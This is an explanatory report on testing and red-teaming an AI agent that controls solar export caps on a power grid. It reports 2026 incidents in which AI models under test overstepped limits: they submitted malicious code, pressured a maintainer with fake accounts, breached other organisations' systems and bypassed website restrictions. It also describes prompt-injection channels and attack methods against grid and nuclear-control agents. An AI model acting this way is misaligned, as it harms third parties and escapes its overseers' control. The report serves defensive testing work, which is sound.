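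The team also checked the twin by replaying instructions that trainees had given on the college's own simulators. On average, aircraft in the twin were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles from where the college simulator had put them, depending on the exercise. Between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within the instructors' tolerance of 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically. The researchers examined the rest by hand. This shows that the exam in the twin is close to the one people take, but the check compares one simulator with another, so it provides little evidence about real aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) addresses the wider problem of showing that the twin is accurate enough for its purpose.

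*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the project's plan to use the exam again for another agent. Instructors would also grade interpretability, meaning whether the agent's decisions are logically coherent.

Before the solar agent leaves this stage, the utility should know the twin's typical error, and that error should be smaller than the safety margin on the cap. The agent should then pass tests on days that neither it nor its developers have seen.

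### Hardware in the loop

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real controllers to a simulated grid. A computer calculates the voltages in real time and sends them to the controller, which responds as it would in a substation. The utility could put the street's local controller and an inverter on a bench and let the agent send them caps.

This often reveals mismatches between what the agent orders and what the equipment does. Suppose the agent sends a cap of 51 kilowatts, which would put the voltage at the houses just under 440 volts. If the controller accepts only multiples of five and rounds up, it will apply 55 kilowatts and the voltage will reach about 441.5. The agent's log will show a safe order, and a software simulation that assumed the controller applies orders exactly would show a safe voltage.

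Engineers should also test the two timing requirements on the bench, because both depend on equipment that must work without the agent. They can cut the connection halfway through a command or restart the controller, then check whether the cap still expires on time. If the fallback fails even once, the agent should not go any further until engineers know why.

A test bench with one inverter cannot reproduce a street with 40 inverters made by different companies and installed over 15 years, and it also leaves out the control room staff.

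### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live telemetry and proposes caps, but it has no connection for sending them. Operators carry on as before, and engineers later compare the operators' decisions with the agent's.

Live data are messier than test data. Readings go missing, sensor labels get swapped, and crews write notes in abbreviations the agent has never encountered. Several weeks of shadow running will show whether the earlier tests resembled the real job.

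The comparison is limited, though, because the grid never responds to the agent's choices. If the operator sets a cap of 45 kilowatts and the agent proposed 55, nobody sees the voltage that 55 would have caused. Engineers have to estimate it with the twin, so any errors in the twin affect the result. The operator's choice may not be correct either, so it is better to have an experienced engineer judge both caps without knowing which came from the agent. Operators should not see the agent's proposals during this stage, because a proposal might influence their decisions. The stage therefore does not test whether they would catch a bad proposal.

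Shadow running should cover the hardest season, which for the solar agent is late spring and summer. By the end, the twin's calculations should show that none of the agent's proposals would have broken a requirement, even with the twin's error added. Staff should also have investigated every large disagreement. Rare faults may not occur in that time, so shadow running does not replace the simulated cases.

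### Limited live use

The agent can then start to set real caps on a few streets. The utility should choose limits that keep the houses safe even if the agent makes the worst choice it can. On a street where engineers have measured the resistance at 0.2 ohms, the utility could restrict the agent to caps between 10 and 30 kilowatts. Even at 30 kilowatts, with the substation at 425 volts, the houses stay at about 439 volts. The 30-kilowatt limit wastes solar power on many afternoons, but the utility can raise it in steps as evidence accumulates.

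Only live use shows how people and equipment react to the agent. Operators may stop reading its proposals, or override it so often that it serves no purpose. The tap changer may respond to a new cap and the agent to the tap changer, so that the voltage starts to swing. A trial on five streets can miss effects that appear on 500, for example when hundreds of caps expire in the same minute. Before each expansion, the utility should simulate the larger number of streets and confirm that staff can switch the agent off and that the fallback takes over when they do. The agent will need monitoring and repeated tests for as long as it remains in service.

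### Why the test itself needs containment

The early stages of testing are safe only if the agent cannot reach anything real from inside the test, and in 2026 several organisations discovered that their agents could.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test of agents' hacking skills. The agents had to solve a security challenge, and testers had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) later wrote, the model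 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and concluded that it had caused no real-world harm.

In other cases the connection was accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant records and found only three of the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth a few weeks later, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

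The problem also extended beyond hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on others. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

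Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model through simulated replicas of the original test in the AISI case. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation. If the solar agent sets a dangerous cap in the twin and notes that no real houses are involved, testers should still record a failure. The agent will use much the same interface on the real street and could make the same assumption there.

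#### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had resumed most testing by 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during runs and reassessing how it designs its tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to work without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the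 second statement may be false, and a model that believes it may conclude that a real system is part of the exercise.

Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that a task can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it. But a utility needs to know how its agent behaves when no cap will work. It can still test such cases if the environment is sealed and alerting an operator counts as a correct answer.

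#### Official guidance on test environments

Three US agencies, NIST (the national standards institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and using infrastructure that testers discard after one use. They advise designers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration errors. They also recommend using AI systems for red-teaming only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing these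 environments.

Australia followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*. It recommends credentials that expire quickly, advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The Australian guidance concerns tests of agents for cyber security work and excludes systems in live service. The US practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although NIST, NSA and CISA say that some may apply to those who deploy them. Neither document is mainly about utilities, but the US agencies' definition of a control incident includes physical equipment, so it covers an agent that manipulates actuators without authorisation.

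A utility can adapt most of this advice to its own test bench. The bench should have its own network with no route to a live substation, and passwords that work nowhere else. Test devices need names and addresses that no live device uses. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. During shadow running, data should flow only from the grid to the agent. Before each session, an engineer should try to reach a live controller from the bench and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

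## How is an infrastructure agent red-teamed?

So far, engineers have tested the solar agent on cases they chose as typical or difficult. A red team uses the sealed test bench or the digital twin to look for cases the engineers left out.

### Scope and rules of engagement

The utility and the red team first write down what the team may attack. For the solar agent, this should be the whole installation: the model, its instructions, tools and memory, the safety gate, the local controller and the fallback. An attack on the model alone can show that the agent will request a bad cap, but not whether that request would raise the voltage at the houses.

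The attacks a red team excludes matter as much as the ones it tries. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents running a simulated nuclear control room. It excluded physical access, legitimate operator credentials, direct use of the control console and attacks on the companies that host the models. These limits are reasonable for a study of how agents respond to messages. But a utility that copies them can't conclude from a good result that its system is safe from an intruder with a stolen password.

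The rules of engagement list the networks and accounts the team may use, the hours it may work, and the people who can stop the exercise. They should also cover how records of successful attacks are stored, because those records are themselves dangerous. Early exercises should avoid live equipment. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt a service.

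The team should run some sessions with no attacker. If the agent sets an unsafe cap in 2 of 100 of these sessions, the team cannot attribute every unsafe cap in the other sessions to its attacks. Lee and colleagues record such spontaneous failures separately.

### Attackers, channels and access

A channel is any route through which an outsider's words or numbers can reach the agent. Lee and colleagues give their attackers four: messages from outside the organisation, messages from somebody posing as a colleague, documents from a compromised supplier, and the output of a compromised helper agent. The table applies these to the solar agent and adds an intruder on the OT network.

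| Attacker | Channel into the solar agent | Result the team tries to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public notices, customers' messages | The agent expects heavy demand that never comes and leaves the cap too high |
| Person posing as a colleague | Operators' messages, maintenance notes | The agent raises a cap on a supervisor's supposed authority |
| Compromised supplier | Cable records, manuals, software updates | The agent calculates with too low a resistance |
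| Compromised helper agent | Forecasts | The agent plans around false numbers |
| Intruder on the OT network | Voltage readings | The agent reads 415 volts when the substation is at 425 |

The supplier's row may deserve more time than the last row, even though the last row looks most like hacking. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical assistant that helps a transmission operator with incidents and maintenance planning. It reads engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories. Without needing access to the control room, an attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. An operator who is tired and short of time accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Other tools then reuse the same bad information, which slows the recovery.

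The team also has to decide how much the attacker knows. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only what an outsider might see. NRT-Bench's black-box attackers, for example, learn whether something blocked their last message, roughly what state the plant is in and how many alarms are active. In a white-box test, they would also see the full change in the plant's state, the reasons for the guardrails' decisions and all the messages among the agents. Black-box tests represent an outsider's attack more realistically, while white-box tests find weaknesses faster and are a better guide to what an insider or a patient intruder could do. For a small utility with two weeks of a red team's time, I expect a white-box test to be the better choice.

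### Attempts, harm and records

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If an attack works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The utility should therefore base the number of test attempts for each channel on how many an attacker could make through it. An attacker who can submit a customer message every minute gets far more attempts than one who must corrupt a supplier's manual.

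Next the team should define harm by what happens to the physical system. For the solar street, an attack could count as successful if the true voltage at any simulated house stays above 440 volts for more than 60 seconds. A second measure should cover caps that the attacker makes needlessly low, since an attacker may want to waste power or destabilise the grid by switching off solar panels on many streets at once. If the agent requests an unsafe cap and the safety gate blocks it, the team should record a near miss, because the gate might fail next time.

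The team should also score what the agent tells the operator, because an operator who reads only a summary that omits a harmful action would have no reason to intervene. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

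Finally, someone else must be able to work out what happened from the records. NRT-Bench logs every incoming message, prompt, response, approval decision and change in the plant's state, in files that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. An engineer can then find the message that caused the loss and replay the session after a repair.

### NRT-Bench: five agents in a nuclear control room

NRT-Bench (June 2026), from the Korean company AIM Intelligence and the research institute KAERI, is the closest published test to the situation of an infrastructure operator. It is set in a nuclear plant because the operating practice there is well documented and the industry has defined a short list of critical safety functions, such as controlling the reaction, removing heat from the core and keeping the containment intact.

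Five AI agents run the simulated plant. A senior reactor operator has final command. A reactor operator and a turbine operator each run one side of the plant, a field operator carries out minor tasks, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. In each simulation run, the same model plays all five roles. Fixed rules grade each action by its type, the equipment it affects and the state of the plant, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading an agent to describe a major action as routine. Actions with a high grade need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor.

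The attacker has up to ten turns. After each one, it receives a summary of its message's effects and can adapt the next message. The simulator recalculates six safety functions at every time step and rates each as intact, degraded or lost. If any function is lost, the run ends and the attacker wins. No language model judges the outcome, which removes a common source of error in this kind of research.

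Lee and colleagues used the venue to replay 149 recorded attack sessions, word for word, against four models. For two of those models, they also had an attacking model generate 574 new sessions each, so that the attacker could respond to its target.

| Model | Replayed sessions lost, of 149 | Sessions that only this model lost | Fresh sessions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | 37.5% |
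| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the best score in the replay but the worse of the two scores against fresh attacks, so a utility that chose its model by replay score could have picked the one that an adaptive attacker defeats more often. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the replay set leaves out some configurations and any session with fewer than three attacker turns. Almost all successful attacks succeeded within three turns, so this filter probably removed some of the quickest ones. Even so, a fourfold difference for one model is hard to explain by filtering alone.

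#### Do the models fail in different places?

Lee and colleagues report as their principal finding that, of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one model but none defeated all four. They suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could block attacks that a single model would let through. Such a panel would have blocked every attack in these sessions, though they describe this result as an upper bound.

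The numbers are less surprising than they look. Suppose that the four models failed independently, each at its own rate. The expected number of sessions that defeat at least one of them would be

149 × (1 − 0.913 × 0.886 × 0.886 × 0.879) ≈ 55

and the expected number that defeat all four would be about 0.02. The observed figures of 50 and 0 are close to this, with slightly more overlap than chance would produce. So the result does not show that the models have complementary weaknesses. It is also what one would see if each model failed more or less at random on about a tenth of the sessions.

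A simple test is to replay the same sessions twice against the same model. If the two runs fail on different sessions, much of the apparent diversity in failures is randomness. NRT-Bench ran each model with a single seed (the number that fixes the random choices), so its results cannot show this. Dziemian and colleagues did repeat successful attacks on the same models, and many did not work the second time. Some of the differences in NRT-Bench may still be real. Gemma failed 7 of the 18 sessions aimed at masking a pressure alarm, while GPT-5.4 mini failed only one.

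#### Why the same guardrails helped one model and not the other

Lee and colleagues also used the fresh attacks to test ten guardrails, which they switched on or off together. These include checks on a message's origin, a rule that two agents must agree on major actions, and a requirement to cite a procedure. The table gives the share of sessions the attacker won, with 72 sessions planned for each figure.

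| Plant at the start | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Present | 18% → 1% | 33% → 43% |
| Steady | Absent | 26% → 21% | 38% → 33% |
| Coolant leak | Present | 40% → 29% | 33% → 33% |
| Coolant leak | Absent | 24% → 29% | 41% → 44% |

In the first row, the guardrails cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 13 sessions to one, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 24 to 31. Lee and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they have not tested it directly. The guardrails act on recognisable structures, such as a formal request for an action or a citation of a procedure, but Claude Haiku 4.5 put more of its harmful turns into ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not catch.

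The safety adviser provides a second one, with better evidence. It is an AI agent running on the same model as the rest of the team, so it adds little protection if the same trick fools it too. The logs show that the Claude adviser approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority, while the GPT adviser rejected the same messages. With the guardrails on and the plant steady, adding the adviser reduced GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 sessions to one, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more sessions with the adviser than without it.

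I would put more weight on the benefit to GPT than on the harm to Claude.

A fall from 13 sessions to one is very unlikely to be due to chance, but seven extra losses in 72 could easily be. Across all configurations, the guardrails lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 6.9 percentage points and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.1, though the second figure is compatible with no effect. Whether or not that increase is real, a utility has to test its guardrails with the model it will use, and test them again if the vendor changes that model.

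Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. The plant is an abstract simulator that exchanges text and numbers, so the results concern how agents coordinate under pressure, not how a reactor behaves. The replayed attacks came partly from sessions against one model and may suit its weaknesses. The four models are also small. Larger models might resist better, but a utility that wants to run a model on its own hardware may well choose one this size.

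### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Earlier tests, which NIST published in January 2025, also found that fresh attacks succeeded more often than replayed ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the group now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agents that did simulated office work, such as handling email and files, while some of the material they read carried hidden instructions. The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81 per cent.

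That model is long out of date, but the method is still sound. The 11 per cent figure measured resistance to attacks that the developer could already have seen. Holding back some tasks also guarded against the red team tuning an attack so closely to one case that it would fail on others.

CAISI also repeated attacks involving five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every task had an independent 57 per cent chance on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The rate was lower because some tasks usually worked while others kept failing. A red team should therefore report each harmful outcome separately. An average would overstate the risk from a solar agent that attackers can easily trick into sending a pointless report but can hardly ever trick into raising a cap.

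An attacker who has several turns can start with a harmless question, learn from the reply and build up trust. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which people succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time over several turns, against defences that had held single-turn attacks below 10 per cent. In their own fresh sessions, gradual escalation succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini 29 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 half the time, and only impersonating somebody in authority worked better. For the solar agent, the turns might be maintenance notes spread over a week, so the red team should test the agent without resetting its memory after each message.

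### Human and automated red teams

Public competitions bring in far more people than a utility could hire. Dziemian and colleagues analysed one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

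The attackers had only one turn, but they had the unrealistic advantages of seeing the agent's conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit on single-turn vulnerability, and warn that participants spread their effort unevenly. Participants' skill also varied. Five families of attack worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and in four of them every example came from a single person. A utility that hires two competent testers may therefore miss a problem that another tester would have found.

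The competition's results also complicate NRT-Bench's hopeful finding about panels. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also beat each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks which transfer may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. NRT-Bench replayed both successful and unsuccessful sessions from one attacking model, so it probably contained few attacks as strong as those that beat Claude Opus 4.5. A utility should not rely on a second model to stop an attack strong enough to get past the first.

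Organisers have repeated the competition since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week contest in which entrants attack agents as companies sell them, for large prizes. The newest models do very well against attacks carried over from earlier rounds, and some let through fewer than 1 per cent.

In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, showed how misleading that can be. Sixteen AI agents attacked together in eight teams, sharing notes and comparing results. In each of 100 scenarios, the defending agent had an ordinary task, and the data it read contained a hidden attack. The swarm could make at most 320 attempts per scenario.

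Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from three older Gemini models in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. A red team using any of those attackers would have reported a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full budget. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted in only one scenario.

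These figures do not translate directly into harm. The target was an arbitrary, usually harmless action unrelated to the task, and a model might refuse a dangerous one. The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google places around its models. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios in 25 attempts against an older model. But at a utility, a dangerous action can look ordinary. A cap of 60 kilowatts is a normal value, and the agent would need the substation's voltage to detect a problem with it.

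Automated attackers are well suited to tests that a utility must repeat, such as checking a new version of the vendor's model overnight. But PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automated red-teaming, tests behaviour that passes through a model and does not execute or control real autonomous actions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. The utility would have to connect such a tool to its own simulator to see how the agent's actions affect the voltage. People are still better able to notice that a crew's abbreviations confuse the agent, or that nobody checks who edits the cable records.

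Testers also need to contain the attacking agent. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found that the target of an automated attack can take over the machine the attacking agent runs on, even when that agent uses a leading model. The paper advises designing the agent's environment as if the model might do anything.

### How capable an attacker to assume

Red teams imitate attackers, and attackers have become more capable. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported tests of AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment.

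The laboratory result makes it hard to defend the old assumption that an attacker would need months and a rare knowledge of industrial equipment to get near the controllers, although it does not show how likely a break-in is at any particular utility. The solar agent's red team should include sessions in which the attacker is already on the OT network and can alter some of the voltage readings. It should also assume that the attacker can keep trying for as long as the channel stays open.

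Planning ability varies widely between models. Sabin reports that the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan complete attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in between 18 and 32 per cent. The models did not carry out the attacks, and they had only a simple set of supporting tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that judging a model in isolation understates the risk, so the red team should specify its attacker's model, tools and budget.

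A test can also fail because the attacking model refuses to attack. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that, in earlier work by Booz Allen, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a model from the same family tuned for cyber security carried it out. If a red team's model refuses to attack the solar agent, the agent's defences haven't been tested, and the team should record the attempt as incomplete rather than as a successful defence.

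### What the published guides add

Most utilities have never red-teamed an agent, and a checklist helps them test for more than the problems they already worry about. The best known is the Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*. It covers testing of the agent's whole workflow and its links to other agents, as well as the model, and has 12 categories of threat. Each category comes with step-by-step procedures, test requirements and advice on logging, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming*.

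Three of the categories listed in Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025) are easy to overlook: corruption of an agent's long-term memory, attempts to bypass the human who checks its actions, and untraceability, in which an attacker hides where an action came from. The team can easily test the solar agent for untraceability. After a successful attack, they give the logs to an engineer who was not present and ask what raised the cap. If the engineer cannot tell, the inadequate logs are a second fault.

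The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on large language models, with a new edition in August 2026. The list is useful mainly as a shared vocabulary. Lee and colleagues attach OWASP labels to the attacks in their dataset. A utility that labels its red team's attacks in the same way can see which kinds of weakness the team never tried, and can describe a finding to a vendor in terms the vendor already uses.

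Both organisations write for software in general, so their threat categories and top-ten risks don't include local limits, such as a maximum of 440 volts on a particular street. A utility still has to define harm using its own hazard analysis.

### Repair and retest

After a successful attack, engineers can usually choose between several repairs. If a false maintenance note led the solar agent to raise a cap, they could rewrite the agent's instructions to make it less likely to act on such notes. They could also stop treating notes as a source of voltage data, or have the safety gate recalculate the voltage from measurements. The first repair is the quickest, but it works only if the model also rejects the next version of the false note. The other two stop the note from influencing the cap.

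The team then replays the recorded attack several times. Parts of this work can be automated. The US national laboratory PNNL (2026) describes an AI agent called ALOHA that reconstructs a reported cyberattack so that staff can test their defences against it and update them where necessary.

Passing the replay shows only that the old attack no longer works. The red team should get a new budget of attempts against the repaired agent, with full knowledge of the repair. Engineers should also rerun the ordinary cases, because an agent that ignores every maintenance note would be very hard to trick through those notes but would also miss a genuine one saying that a crew has moved the street to another transformer.

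## Do gates, guardrails and human approval hold when tested?

Most published safety designs for agents on power grids now rely on a gate. The agent proposes an action, a trusted calculation predicts its effect, and the gate allows or refuses the action. For example, a gate that recalculates the voltage can stop a bad cap regardless of why the agent requested it.

On the solar street, the gate checks that the request is correctly formatted and that the number is within the permitted range. It then refuses any cap that would put the calculated voltage above 440 volts. Only the gate has the credentials for the local controllers, so the agent cannot bypass it.

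### The simplex architecture

The idea is much older than language models. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to upgrade control software while the plant was running. Standard practice was to run identical software on several computers and use the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy would contain the same error. It also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

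*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of a simplex architecture: a high-performance controller whose safety can't be guaranteed, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The safe controller only has to keep the system out of danger, so it can perform less well than the other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same arrangement to controllers built on the large general-purpose models that also power LLM agents.

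In Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and elaborate, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

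For the solar street, the agent is the high-performance controller and the 20-kilowatt fallback is the safe one. A gate does only part of the monitor's job because it acts only when the agent makes a request. If the tap changer raises the voltage while a cap is in force, the gate has no request to refuse. The utility therefore needs its other two requirements, which lower the cap when the voltage is too high and make every cap expire. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice in industry, borrows the separation between proposer and checker but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified simplex system. Those guarantees should not be assumed for most gates around LLM agents either.

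Sha and colleagues also assumed that the state of the plant is observable, and recent tests of gates show how much depends on that.

### Zero unsafe releases

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a gate of this kind on a small standard model of a transmission grid with 20 lines and transformers. The gate simulates each proposed action and refuses it if the action would overload a line, cut off part of the grid, exceed a generator's limits or disconnect too many customers. In 500 simulated attacks, the proposer suggested an unsafe action 421 times. Rafy put the same proposals through three other policies.

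| Check before release | Unsafe actions released, of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format and permitted range | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The text filter missed half of the unsafe proposals because it checked for visible signs of an attack, and some attacks had none. TwinGridShield checks what the proposed action would do to the grid rather than the text, so disguising an attack does not help.

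The zero is a weaker result than it looks. The proposer was a program, not a language model, and Rafy set it to choose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time, so the test does not show how easily anyone could fool a real agent. More importantly, the test used the same grid model, with the same data and limits, both to classify actions as unsafe and to determine which ones the gate refused. Rafy points out that the result therefore verifies only that the software follows its own rule. This is worth checking, because a programming error could have let an unsafe action through, but the result would have been the same even if the model had been badly wrong about the grid.

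Rafy's second experiment made the model wrong on purpose. The gate kept its original figures while the simulated grid used different ones.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted, customers' demand misread | Unsafe actions accepted, line ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

A line's rating is the most power it can safely carry. If the model rates a line at 100 megawatts when it can carry only 80, the gate will release any action that puts 90 megawatts on it. Errors in measured demand did less damage because some readings were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, whereas the ratings were all wrong in the same direction. In both cases the gate refused no safe actions, so operators would have seen no needless refusals to warn them that something was wrong.

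The gate also uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage, so it could not enforce the 440-volt limit on the solar street even with perfect data.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The chance that a bad action gets through is

P(agent proposes it) × P(gate misses it, given that the agent proposed it)

If the agent proposes an unsafe cap once in 100 requests and the gate independently misses one unsafe cap in 100, an unsafe cap gets through once in 10,000 requests. But if a false voltage reading caused the agent's mistakes and the gate uses the same reading, the gate may miss nearly all of them, which would bring the rate close to one in 100.

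NATS, the UK air traffic service, had a failure of this kind on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces it to a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Two waypoints on the route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, shared the code DVL. The software mixed them up, calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it, and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup system took over, read the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, but no safety incidents were reported as a direct result. The backup could have taken over from a broken computer, but it had the same flaw as the main system.

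Writing the software twice does not fully solve this. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs separately from one specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Twenty-three of the programs succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, if failures were independent, more than one program would have failed on the same test in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, possibly because some parts of a problem are harder and different people make the same mistakes there. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

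*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more so when the models share a developer or base architecture, or are individually accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation, but the models still shared some errors. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for a gate that calculates. In NRT-Bench, the safety adviser ran on the same model as its team and sometimes approved what it should have stopped. But a calculation can also repeat the agent's mistakes if it uses the same data.

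### Giving the gate its own evidence

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested how a gate performs when its data are false. It simulated a 123-bus test feeder, a standard model of a local distribution network, with 26 solar installations. Every request was to raise export caps, a task very close to the solar agent's. Unlike Rafy, Xia kept the true grid separate from the operator's model, and a hidden evaluator judged each request by the true voltages.

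All 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult. The voltage may be at most 5 per cent above its nominal value, and every safe request left it within 1 per cent of that limit.

The ordinary gate estimates voltages across the network from the same telemetry and records that the agent uses, and runs standard statistical tests for bad data. With accurate data, it approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and refused 3 per cent of safe ones. When an attacker falsified the telemetry from the solar installations, the gate approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, and the statistical tests usually failed to detect the false data.

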